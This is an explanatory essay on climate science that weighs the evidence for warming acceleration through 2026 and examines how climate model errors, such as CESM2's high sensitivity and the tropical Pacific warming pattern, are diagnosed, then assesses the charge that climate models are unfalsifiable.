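*How not to detect warming acceleration* (Hausfather, 2026) fitted a continuous line to global temperatures and let its slope change once, in whichever year fitted best. The warming rate was 0.18 °C per decade from 1970 to 2012 and 0.35 °C per decade from 2012 to 2025. It is hard to show that chance would rarely produce such a change.

Claudie Beaulieu and colleagues found no detectable surge in warming in data up to 2023, using a test that allows the change to have occurred in any year. When Hausfather applied the same kind of test to data up to 2025, the p-value was 0.06. If the warming rate had been constant, chance would produce an apparent change at least this large about 6 percent of the time, just above the usual limit of 5 percent. Including El Niño, volcanoes and the sun in the calculation lowered the p-value to below 0.001.

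In 2026 Jin and Pu reported a significant doubling of the warming rate, to 0.40 °C per decade since 2011. Hausfather agrees that warming has sped up but rejects their method. Jin and Pu fitted two separate lines, and the second starts 0.11 °C below the end of the first, which makes it steeper. They also tried every dividing year from 1980 to 2015 and chose the one with the strongest contrast, apparently without adjusting for having tried so many.

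To measure the effect of this, Hausfather generated 5,000 artificial temperature records with constant warming and realistic noise. The procedure found a significant acceleration in 22 to 34 percent of them, depending on how he compared the two trends. A sound test should find one in at most 5 percent. He pointed out that the same mistakes had earlier led to claims of a significant slowdown after 1998.

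Some scientists want to wait for more data. Andrew Dessler said in March 2026 that a definitive statement might need around 30 years of data (Sinclair, *Big if True*, 2026). *How Fast is Earth Warming?* (Open Mind, 2026) argues that there is little doubt that warming has accelerated, but that the amount is still uncertain. This view seems better supported, provided that the corrections for El Niño are roughly right. Dessler's caution applies more to the exact rate, since a single large El Niño near the end of a 15-year period can considerably change the rate measured over that period.

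### What happened in 2025 and 2026

The year 2025 was among the three hottest on record, even without an El Niño. That fits an acceleration in warming well, but it is weak evidence against the explanation that the heat of 2023 and 2024 was a rare fluctuation, since 2025 would probably have ranked high on the old trend too.

A more explicit test came in April 2026, when Hansen's group predicted that 2026 would beat the 2024 record and that 2027 would be hotter still, even though 2026 had so far been cooler than 2024. The group based its prediction on high climate sensitivity and stronger aerosol cooling. On 2 June Hausfather put the chance of a record in 2026 at 26.6 percent. Hansen and colleagues welcomed the disagreement as a way to learn.

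El Niño then strengthened rapidly. The odds of a record year rose from 12 percent in July to 69 percent in August, according to The Straits Times' *It's likely that 2026 will be the hottest year on record* (2026). A post that summer was titled *Why Hansen may end up being right about 2026*. In early November, *State of the climate* (Hausfather, 2026) projected about 1.52 °C above pre-industrial levels for the year, with a 67 percent chance of a record in the average of six datasets. The chance was 97 percent in one dataset and less than 20 percent in another.

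In late November 2026, the world had its first full week above 2 °C of warming since pre-industrial times, according to *Global Temperatures Surpass 2 Degrees Above Pre-Industrial Levels for First Consecutive Week* (Baddour, 2026). The month averaged 2.05 °C in ERA5, a European dataset that combines measurements with a weather model. *The first month above 2C* (Hausfather, 2026) reports that this broke the previous monthly record by 0.27 °C and left 2026 level with 2024 in that dataset, at around 1.6 °C. Other datasets may show November slightly below 2 °C.

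If 2026 sets the record, Hansen's group will deserve credit for a risky forecast. But the result would be only weak evidence about climate sensitivity. Even if the group had been certain of a record, a record would favour its forecast over Hausfather's June odds by less than four to one. Much of what changed after June was the strength of El Niño, which is not evidence of high sensitivity. The forecast resembles the group's Pinatubo forecast, which succeeded but tested the model's long-term response only weakly.

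The heat of November 2026 is more useful as evidence about the trend. Hausfather's fitted trend was about 1.14 °C in early 2016 and 1.48 °C in November 2026. That month was 0.59 °C above the trend, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 °C for the hottest months of earlier strong El Niños. If warming had continued from 2016 at 0.2 °C per decade, the trend would have reached only about 1.36 °C, and El Niño and chance would have had to account for the other 0.69 °C, about 50% more than in any earlier strong El Niño. The comparison is rough because recent hot months helped steepen the fitted trend.

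The new El Niño also makes the timing of the 2023 heat look less strange, though it is still puzzling. The record heat of August and November 2026 again came before El Niño's expected winter peak, but this El Niño was already breaking records in September, while the one in 2023 was only moderate.

### Which explanations have gained support?

The idea that the Hunga Tonga eruption caused the warming has lost the most support, because the eruption's estimated forcing is negative, which would cool the climate. East Asia's clean-up of air pollution has lost support as a cause of the sudden jump, but the faster warming trend makes it more credible as a cause of longer-term warming. El Niño explains much of the heat in 2024 but little of it in 2023, unless its early stages have a larger effect than the usual statistics suggest.

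An internal fluctuation has also become less likely as the whole explanation. If the ocean had released stored heat, the warmer surface would have lost more heat to space and the planet would have gained heat more slowly. Hausfather reports that Earth's energy imbalance instead rose from around 0.5 watts per square metre in the 2000s to around 1.25 over the past decade. Hansen and colleagues give 1.58 for January 2025 to March 2026, after the record heat had passed. A fluctuation could still have contributed by changing the clouds, and Gyuleva, Knutti and Sippel's reconstruction of 2023 and 2024 combined internal variability with forced warming.

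Model runs with corrected inputs have so far left much unsettled. In runs that changed only ship emissions, Yoshioka and colleagues found 0.02 °C of warming this decade, while Quaglia and Visioni found about 0.1 °C in 2023 alone. Schmidt and Hausfather wrote in 2025 that coordinated experiments with several updated forcings were under way. The standard historical runs of CMIP7 will not be enough, because they end in 2021, just before Hunga Tonga erupted.

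The largest open disagreement is about how strongly cleaner air has warmed the planet. Piers Forster and Hausfather calculated a forcing of 0.079 watts per square metre from the shipping rules, several times smaller than the estimate from Hansen's group. Hansen and colleagues expect that observations and better models of how particles affect clouds will resolve the difference. Such measurements could show that one of the estimates is wrong without assuming a value for climate sensitivity, which another hot year could not do.

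## Misses blamed on the model itself

When a model misses, scientists sometimes conclude that it responds wrongly to the right inputs, rather than revising its forcings or the observations. The IPCC did so in 2021, when it gave less weight to the CMIP6 models most sensitive to carbon dioxide. Many researchers also blame the models for simulating ocean warming in the wrong regions, although an omitted forcing may explain part of that miss. Both cases are relevant to the common charge that no observation could count against a climate model.

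### Ten very sensitive models

In *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models*, Zelinka, Myers and colleagues (2020) calculated the climate sensitivity of 27 CMIP6 models from runs in which carbon dioxide suddenly quadruples. The values ranged from 1.8 to 5.6 °C, compared with 2.1 to 4.7 °C in CMIP5, and the average rose from 3.3 to 3.9 °C. Ten models exceeded 4.5 °C, the top of the range that scientists then considered likely. After the team combined related models from the same centre, the rise in the average was not statistically significant (p = 0.16), but the increase in spread was (p = 0.04).

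Most of the rise came from low clouds outside the tropics. As the climate warms, these clouds shrink more in the newer models and reflect less sunlight. One likely reason is a change in how modellers treat clouds that contain both ice and liquid water. Many older models had too much ice in such clouds. Warming turned the ice into droplets, which slowed further warming by reflecting more sunlight. When modellers added liquid to match observations, less ice remained to melt, so this effect weakened. Modelling clouds more realistically could therefore make a model's overall response less realistic, if the old error had been offsetting another one.

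Small changes in clouds matter most in models that are already sensitive. If λ is the extra energy the planet loses to space for each degree of warming, then:

sensitivity = F₂ₓ / λ

With F₂ₓ at 3.93 watts per square metre, a λ of 1.2 gives a sensitivity of 3.3 °C and a λ of 0.8 gives 4.9 °C. A cloud error that lowers λ by 0.1 raises the first sensitivity by 0.3 °C but the second by 0.7 °C.

### Evidence from past climates

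*How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (Carbon Brief, 2022), a guest post by Hausfather and his co-authors, reports that many studies found the most sensitive models reproduced past warming poorly. Defenders of those models could still blame errors in the aerosol forcing, or internal variability that held back the real warming. They have fewer excuses when a model gets a much older climate wrong, because neither industrial pollution nor a run of La Niñas can explain that error.

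CESM2, which has a sensitivity of 5.3 °C, failed this kind of test in both a hot climate and a cold one. In the early Eocene, about 50 million years ago, the air held roughly 1,500 parts per million of carbon dioxide and the world was about 14 °C warmer than before industrialisation. At the height of the last ice age, carbon dioxide was 190 parts per million and the world was about 6 °C colder than before industrialisation. *Simulation of the Eocene hothouse climate using CESM2* (Zhu, 2023) reports that the model made the Eocene too warm and the ice age too cold. An earlier version, with a sensitivity of 4.2 °C, simulated the Eocene well, according to UCAR's *Simulation of past climate shows recent models may be too sensitive to carbon dioxide*.

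Someone could still blame the estimates of past temperatures, which come from fossils and sediments. But for CESM2 to be right, the Eocene would have to have been warmer than estimated and the ice age colder. Hansen's group does argue that the ice age was about 1 °C colder, so this excuse is not absurd.

CESM2 also simulated too much recent northern warming because its input record of fire smoke contained a false jump. That explanation is correct, but it doesn't account for the model's error on the ice age. A modeller can be right to blame the inputs for one miss even when the model's response is also wrong.

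Zhu, Otto-Bliesner and colleagues, in *LGM paleoclimate constraints inform cloud parameterizations and equilibrium climate sensitivity in CESM2*, then tested different versions of the cloud formulas in the atmosphere model and traced the excessive ice-age cooling to new formulas for cloud droplets and ice. An inappropriate limit on the number of ice particles was partly responsible. Removing the limit and calculating the cloud processes in shorter time steps largely eliminated the excess cooling. The model's climate sensitivity fell from above 5 °C to about 4 °C, and the corrected model also simulated twentieth-century warming well.

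The team used the ice age to choose the corrections, so it is no longer an independent test of the corrected model. But the limit on ice particles was physically unjustified whatever the ice-age temperature was. This makes the repair better than one that changes an uncertain number until the model's result fits the evidence.

### Dropping the simple average

Before 2021, the IPCC mostly treated each model as an equally good estimate and averaged them. To project global temperature in its 2021 assessment, it instead combined three studies that weighted models by their agreement with past warming. It also used an emulator set to a climate sensitivity estimated from several kinds of evidence, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. The resulting projections of warming by 2100 were 15 to 29 percent lower than the raw CMIP6 average, depending on the emissions scenario.

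*Climate simulations* (Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues, 2022), a comment in *Nature*, urged other researchers to do the same. It found that keeping only models with a transient climate response between 1.4 and 2.2 °C, which excluded about 40 percent of them, nearly reproduced the IPCC's global projections. It opposed deleting the sensitive models, which remain useful for studying unlikely but severe outcomes and may be good at simulating other things, such as drought.

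So climate scientists declined to save these models' global projections, even though stronger aerosol cooling could have reconciled several of them with past warming. But once researchers have chosen models partly by their match with past warming, that match is no longer independent evidence for the models that remain.

The limits may also have been too strict. Gyuleva and colleagues later estimated the transient climate response at 1.9 to 2.6 °C, so the cutoff of 2.2 °C would exclude models in the upper part of that range. Their argument depends on how the ocean's surface warmed, which most models get wrong.

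### Warming in the wrong places

Models generally project that greenhouse gases will warm the eastern tropical Pacific more than the west and will also warm the Southern Ocean around Antarctica. From 1979 to 2020, the western Pacific warmed strongly, while the eastern equatorial Pacific and the Southern Ocean cooled slightly.

In *Systematic climate model biases in the large-scale pattern of recent sea-surface temperature*, Wills, Dong and colleagues (2022) compared these trends with 598 runs of 16 models. To compare only the pattern of warming in their trend maps, they rescaled each model's average ocean warming to match the observations. In many regions, the observed trend was more than two standard deviations from the models' average, which should happen at any one place only about 5 percent of the time.

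The contrast between warm and cool waters was especially unusual. For each degree of average warming in the tropical oceans, the warmest part of the western Pacific and Indian Oceans warmed by about 1.3 °C. In most models, it warmed by close to 1 °C. Only a few runs of one model, CESM2, reached the observed value, and a test on the ice age had shown that CESM2 was too sensitive.

Wills and colleagues also searched for the pattern of temperature and air pressure that best separated the observations from the models. None of the 598 runs reproduced the observed trend in this pattern, and only one came close. Because they chose the pattern for its mismatch with the models, this is weaker evidence than the result for the warm waters. Dong and others on the team had already linked that ratio in 2019 to how much heat the planet loses to space.

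Internal variability might still explain part of the miss. Wills and colleagues doubt that it explains all of it, because some of the largest differences are in the western Pacific and Indian Ocean, where natural fluctuations over decades are thought to be small. Over the longer period from 1958 to 2021, the trends are even more unusual on average, but the Southern Ocean is more consistent with the models.

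Seager, Henderson and Cane (2022), in *Persistent Discrepancies between Observed and Modeled Trends in the Tropical Pacific Ocean*, examined the temperature contrasts between east and west and between north and south, as well as the depth of the warm surface layer. They concluded that the models get the Pacific's response wrong. Their rival explanation predates most of the evidence. In 1996 Amy Clement, Seager, Cane and Stephen Zebiak used a simple model to show that uniform heating of the Pacific could increase the temperature contrast between east and west. Cold water keeps rising in the east and carries away some of the added heat, while the west simply warms. That prediction was risky, as most large models later gave the opposite answer.

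Researchers openly call this a failure. In *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations*, Simpson, Shaw and colleagues (2025) list the Pacific pattern as a discrepancy, along with the strengthening winter jet stream over the North Atlantic and the increase in summer high-pressure systems over Greenland. They count the models' simulation of global warming as a success, but note that it tends to include too much warming in the tropical Pacific.

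The models missed a related change in Antarctic sea ice. The IPCC's 2013 assessment estimated that the ice's extent had grown by 1.2 to 1.8 percent per decade from 1979 to 2012, while most models simulated a decline. *Biases in Climate Model Global Warming Trends* (Mutton and Andrews, 2025) found that newer models still had this problem for 1985 to 2014. The ice then shrank abruptly in 2016 and reached record lows in 2023. This later decline is in the direction the models predicted, but their simulations of the earlier period were still wrong.

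### Could meltwater explain it?

Most CMIP6 models do not simulate shrinking ice sheets, so they leave out the fresh water that melting ice adds to the ocean. Richard Bintanja and colleagues proposed in 2013 that this water explained the growth of Antarctic sea ice. Fresh water is lighter than salt water and stays near the surface, where it keeps warmer water from rising. The surface then cools and more of it freezes.

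The omission is real, since satellites measure the ice sheets' loss of mass. The melting is largely a response to warming, but in a model whose ice sheets don't change, it has to be an input. Adding it makes up for a process the model lacks, as well as supplying a missing number.

Model runs with added meltwater disagree about its effect. In 2016 Andrew Pauling and colleagues added fresh water to the climate model CESM1 from 1980 to 2013. Amounts within the range of estimated Antarctic ice loss, 119 to 544 billion tonnes a year, had no significant effect on sea ice. Even 3,000 billion tonnes a year could not offset the simulated decline in sea ice over any period of 20 years or more. They also noted that extra rain and snow in the CMIP5 models already added about 2,600 billion tonnes a year to the Southern Ocean compared with preindustrial times.

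In 2023, Gavin Schmidt and colleagues added estimates of the meltwater from 1990 to 2019 to a NASA model. The model's trend in Antarctic sea ice changed from decline to growth, and most other comparisons with observations improved. That year, Lettie Roach and colleagues also constrained the model with observed winds. Wind and meltwater contributed about equally to the ocean's surface cooling, but wind contributed more to the sea ice. Even with both, the model reproduced only part of the ice loss after 2015.

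The main uncertainty with sulphate was the size of the forcing. Scientists know the amount of meltwater fairly well, but models differ in how strongly the ocean responds to it. So a team whose model improves when they add meltwater still needs to show that the model's ocean mixes fresh water realistically.

Meltwater may also help explain the miss in the tropical Pacific. Yue Dong and colleagues found in 2022 that it cooled the southeastern tropical Pacific as well as the Southern Ocean in the climate model CESM1. But the pattern that Wills and colleagues isolated grew steadily from 1979 to 2003 and then hardly changed, whereas Antarctica lost ice faster after 2003 than before. The meltwater also kept flowing when Antarctic sea ice collapsed in 2016. Meltwater probably explains part of the miss in the Southern Ocean, but much less of the miss in the tropics.

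If an omitted forcing does not account for the Pacific pattern, researchers have to look for an error in how models represent the ocean or the air above it. *Fresh Eyes on CMIP Model Biases* (Brown, Bischof and colleagues, 2026) reviews a long-standing error in which models make the eastern tropical oceans too warm on average, and attributes it to weak winds, too little vertical mixing and badly represented clouds. An error in the average does not have to cause an error in the trend, but the same processes affect both.

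Finer grids may help to find the fault. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *New Generation of Climate Models Sheds First Light on Long-Standing Pacific Puzzle* describes a version of the ICON model that can represent ocean eddies, which are swirling currents too small for most climate models to represent, and should form low clouds near the Andes more realistically. EERIE's *All things CMIP7* (2026) reports that researchers discussed some of the first sea surface temperature trends from CMIP7 in November 2026.

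### Why blame is hard to place inside a model

Lenhard and Winsberg (2010) doubt that scientists can trace a climate model's failures to particular parts. O'Loughlin sets out their reasons in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*. The parts interact at every time step, so the output does not come from separate results that someone could inspect one by one. Programmers also build later parts around makeshift fixes, or kludges, which then become hard to remove.

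The formula for sensitivity shows how interactions between errors can make blame hard to divide. Suppose two cloud errors each lower λ by 0.25 in a model where it should be 1.2. Either error alone raises the sensitivity by about 0.9 °C, but together they raise it by 2.3 °C. About 0.6 °C of the combined increase can't be attributed to either error alone. In this simple case, a scientist can avoid the problem by measuring each error's effect on λ, because those effects add. Lenhard and Winsberg claim that a real model often has no such quantity.

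They supported it with a project that began in 1989, in which 31 groups ran their atmosphere models with the same observed sea temperatures. One aim was to learn which parts of the models caused which errors, but according to a 1998 review, many errors remained unexplained. O'Loughlin answers that this is weak evidence about whether anyone can understand a single model. The 31 models differed in many ways at once, and the people who knew each one worked at different institutions. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider had warned in 1979 that researchers should make only one change at a time to understand cause and effect.

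Some of the project's smaller studies found the source of an error. In 1995, Peter Gleckler and colleagues noticed that several models implied that the ocean carried heat the wrong way across much of the southern hemisphere. They suspected that the models' clouds were the cause, so they replaced the simulated cloud effects with observed ones and repeated the calculation. The heat then flowed in the right direction, which probably would not have happened if clouds had not been the cause.

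A test can also show that a suspected part of a model is not to blame for a miss. Sengupta and Boyle (1997) compared four related models, three of which used the same formula for rising air in storm clouds. Even among those three, the errors were not similar. Differences in how the models treated land and radiation apparently mattered more than the formula.

Lenhard and Winsberg could reply that such tests show only what a part does in combination with the rest of the model. O'Loughlin objects that this reply could be made to any diagnosis, so the scientific record could never count against their view. He is right to reject their general claim, and the faulty limit on ice particles in CESM2 is a good counterexample to it. But nobody has yet found a comparable fault behind the Pacific pattern, so their pessimism still fits that case fairly well.

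Some parts of a model are also deliberately unrealistic. Winsberg, Morrison and Harvard call these parts pseudo-detail in *Climate Models for Guiding Action*. For instance, one cloud formula includes a process that breaks up large particles, although no such process exists in nature. Modellers added it because the simulated particles grew too big. A part like this would fail a direct comparison with real clouds, but removing it could make the model worse.

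O'Loughlin suggests that modellers keep a shared list of known errors, their sources and the methods that exposed them. He also wants researchers to write down, before they see the results, which errors they expect. That would make it harder to blame a miss afterwards on whichever error happens to fit.

### Are climate models unfalsifiable?

The strongest version of the charge goes as follows. Whenever projections miss, scientists can blame the forcings, internal variability or the data, and if those excuses fail, they can blame one version of a model and replace it with another. CMIP6 models have climate sensitivities from 1.8 to 5.6 °C, so some model will match almost any plausible warming, and when the hottest models failed, the IPCC gave them less weight. Models reproduce past temperatures, but their developers already knew those temperatures. Kummer argues in *Insights from Karl Popper*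 that even successful forecasts of warming prove little, because anyone could have predicted that a warming world would go on warming. If no result could ever count against the models, the research is a degenerating programme in Lakatos's sense.

Kummer's point about continued warming is fair for forecasts made in the 1990s but wrong for the earliest ones, since global temperature had been flat or falling for decades when scientists made them. He also proposed running old models with the forcings that later occurred. Hausfather and colleagues ran a simpler version of that test on 17 old projections, and some of them failed.

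The rest of the charge treats three claims as one, though different evidence would count against each. The most specific is that a particular model version is good enough for a stated purpose. Evidence has counted against such claims, as it did for CESM2's estimate of future warming. The purpose matters because a model can be adequate for global climate sensitivity and useless for rainfall around the Great Lakes, as Winsberg and colleagues explain. But modellers have to state the purpose before the test, because otherwise they could excuse any failure by saying the model was never meant for that.

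A broader claim is that climate sensitivity probably lies between 2.5 and 4 °C. No single observation can refute a range that allows for exceptions, but evidence can make it improbable. A rough estimate from recent warming is:

sensitivity ≈ F₂ₓ × ΔT / (ΔF − N)

N is the rate at which the planet is still gaining heat. With 1.2 °C of warming, a forcing of 2.72 watts per square metre and an N of 0.8, the estimate is about 2.5 °C. If measurements showed that aerosol forcing was only −0.4 watts per square metre instead of −1.1, the estimate would fall to 1.8 °C, well below the range. With an aerosol forcing of −1.7, it would rise to 3.6 °C.

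Defenders of the range could answer the low estimate by saying that the cool eastern Pacific has temporarily held back warming. Cool water there does favour low clouds, which reflect sunlight. This explanation would become a poor excuse if the eastern Pacific stayed cool for many more decades, or if past climates also pointed to a low sensitivity, which so far they do not. A study in EGU's *Climate Sensitivity, Radiative Feedbacks, and the Pattern Effect* (2026) reports that combining evidence from past climates with an allowance for such ocean temperature patterns narrows the estimates further.

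A failed model version hardly affects the broadest claim, that greenhouse gases warm the climate, because scientists can check the physics behind it without a climate model. In 2015 Daniel Feldman and colleagues reported measurements of infrared radiation at two sites in the United States. From 2000 to 2010, as carbon dioxide rose by 22 parts per million, the heat it sent down to the ground increased by 0.2 watts per square metre. If the instruments had found no increase, that would have been strong evidence against the claim. A long-term loss of heat from the ocean while greenhouse gases rose, with no other forcing to explain it, would also count against it.

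The claim also passed an earlier test that it could have failed. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated the effect of doubling carbon dioxide with a model of a single column of air. The surface and lower atmosphere warmed, but the stratosphere cooled. A simplified energy balance shows why. Let T be the temperature of a layer of the stratosphere, Q the sunlight that its ozone absorbs, F the infrared radiation arriving from below, and ε how strongly the layer absorbs and emits infrared. Then:

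T⁴ is proportional to F + Q/ε

More carbon dioxide increases ε, so the stratosphere can be cooler and still radiate away the heat it absorbs from sunlight. A brighter sun would instead increase Q and warm both the stratosphere and the surface.

The 1967 model predicted warming in the lower atmosphere and cooling in the stratosphere. Nobody could have tuned it to match the observed cooling, because satellites did not begin continuous measurements of the stratosphere until the late 1970s. Simpson and colleagues report that improved observations came to support the prediction. If the stratosphere had warmed too, the sun would have been a much more likely cause than carbon dioxide.

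Ozone loss complicates the test because it would have cooled the stratosphere even without extra carbon dioxide. Industrial gases destroyed part of the ozone layer, which lowered Q. The ozone loss explains much of the cooling in the lower stratosphere. But ozone stopped declining in the late 1990s, and the upper stratosphere kept cooling, as the carbon dioxide explanation requires.

The cooling of the stratosphere is strong evidence against the sun as the main cause of recent warming, but it barely helps in choosing between a climate sensitivity of 2 °C and one of 5 °C. The difference between those values depends mostly on clouds far below the stratosphere.
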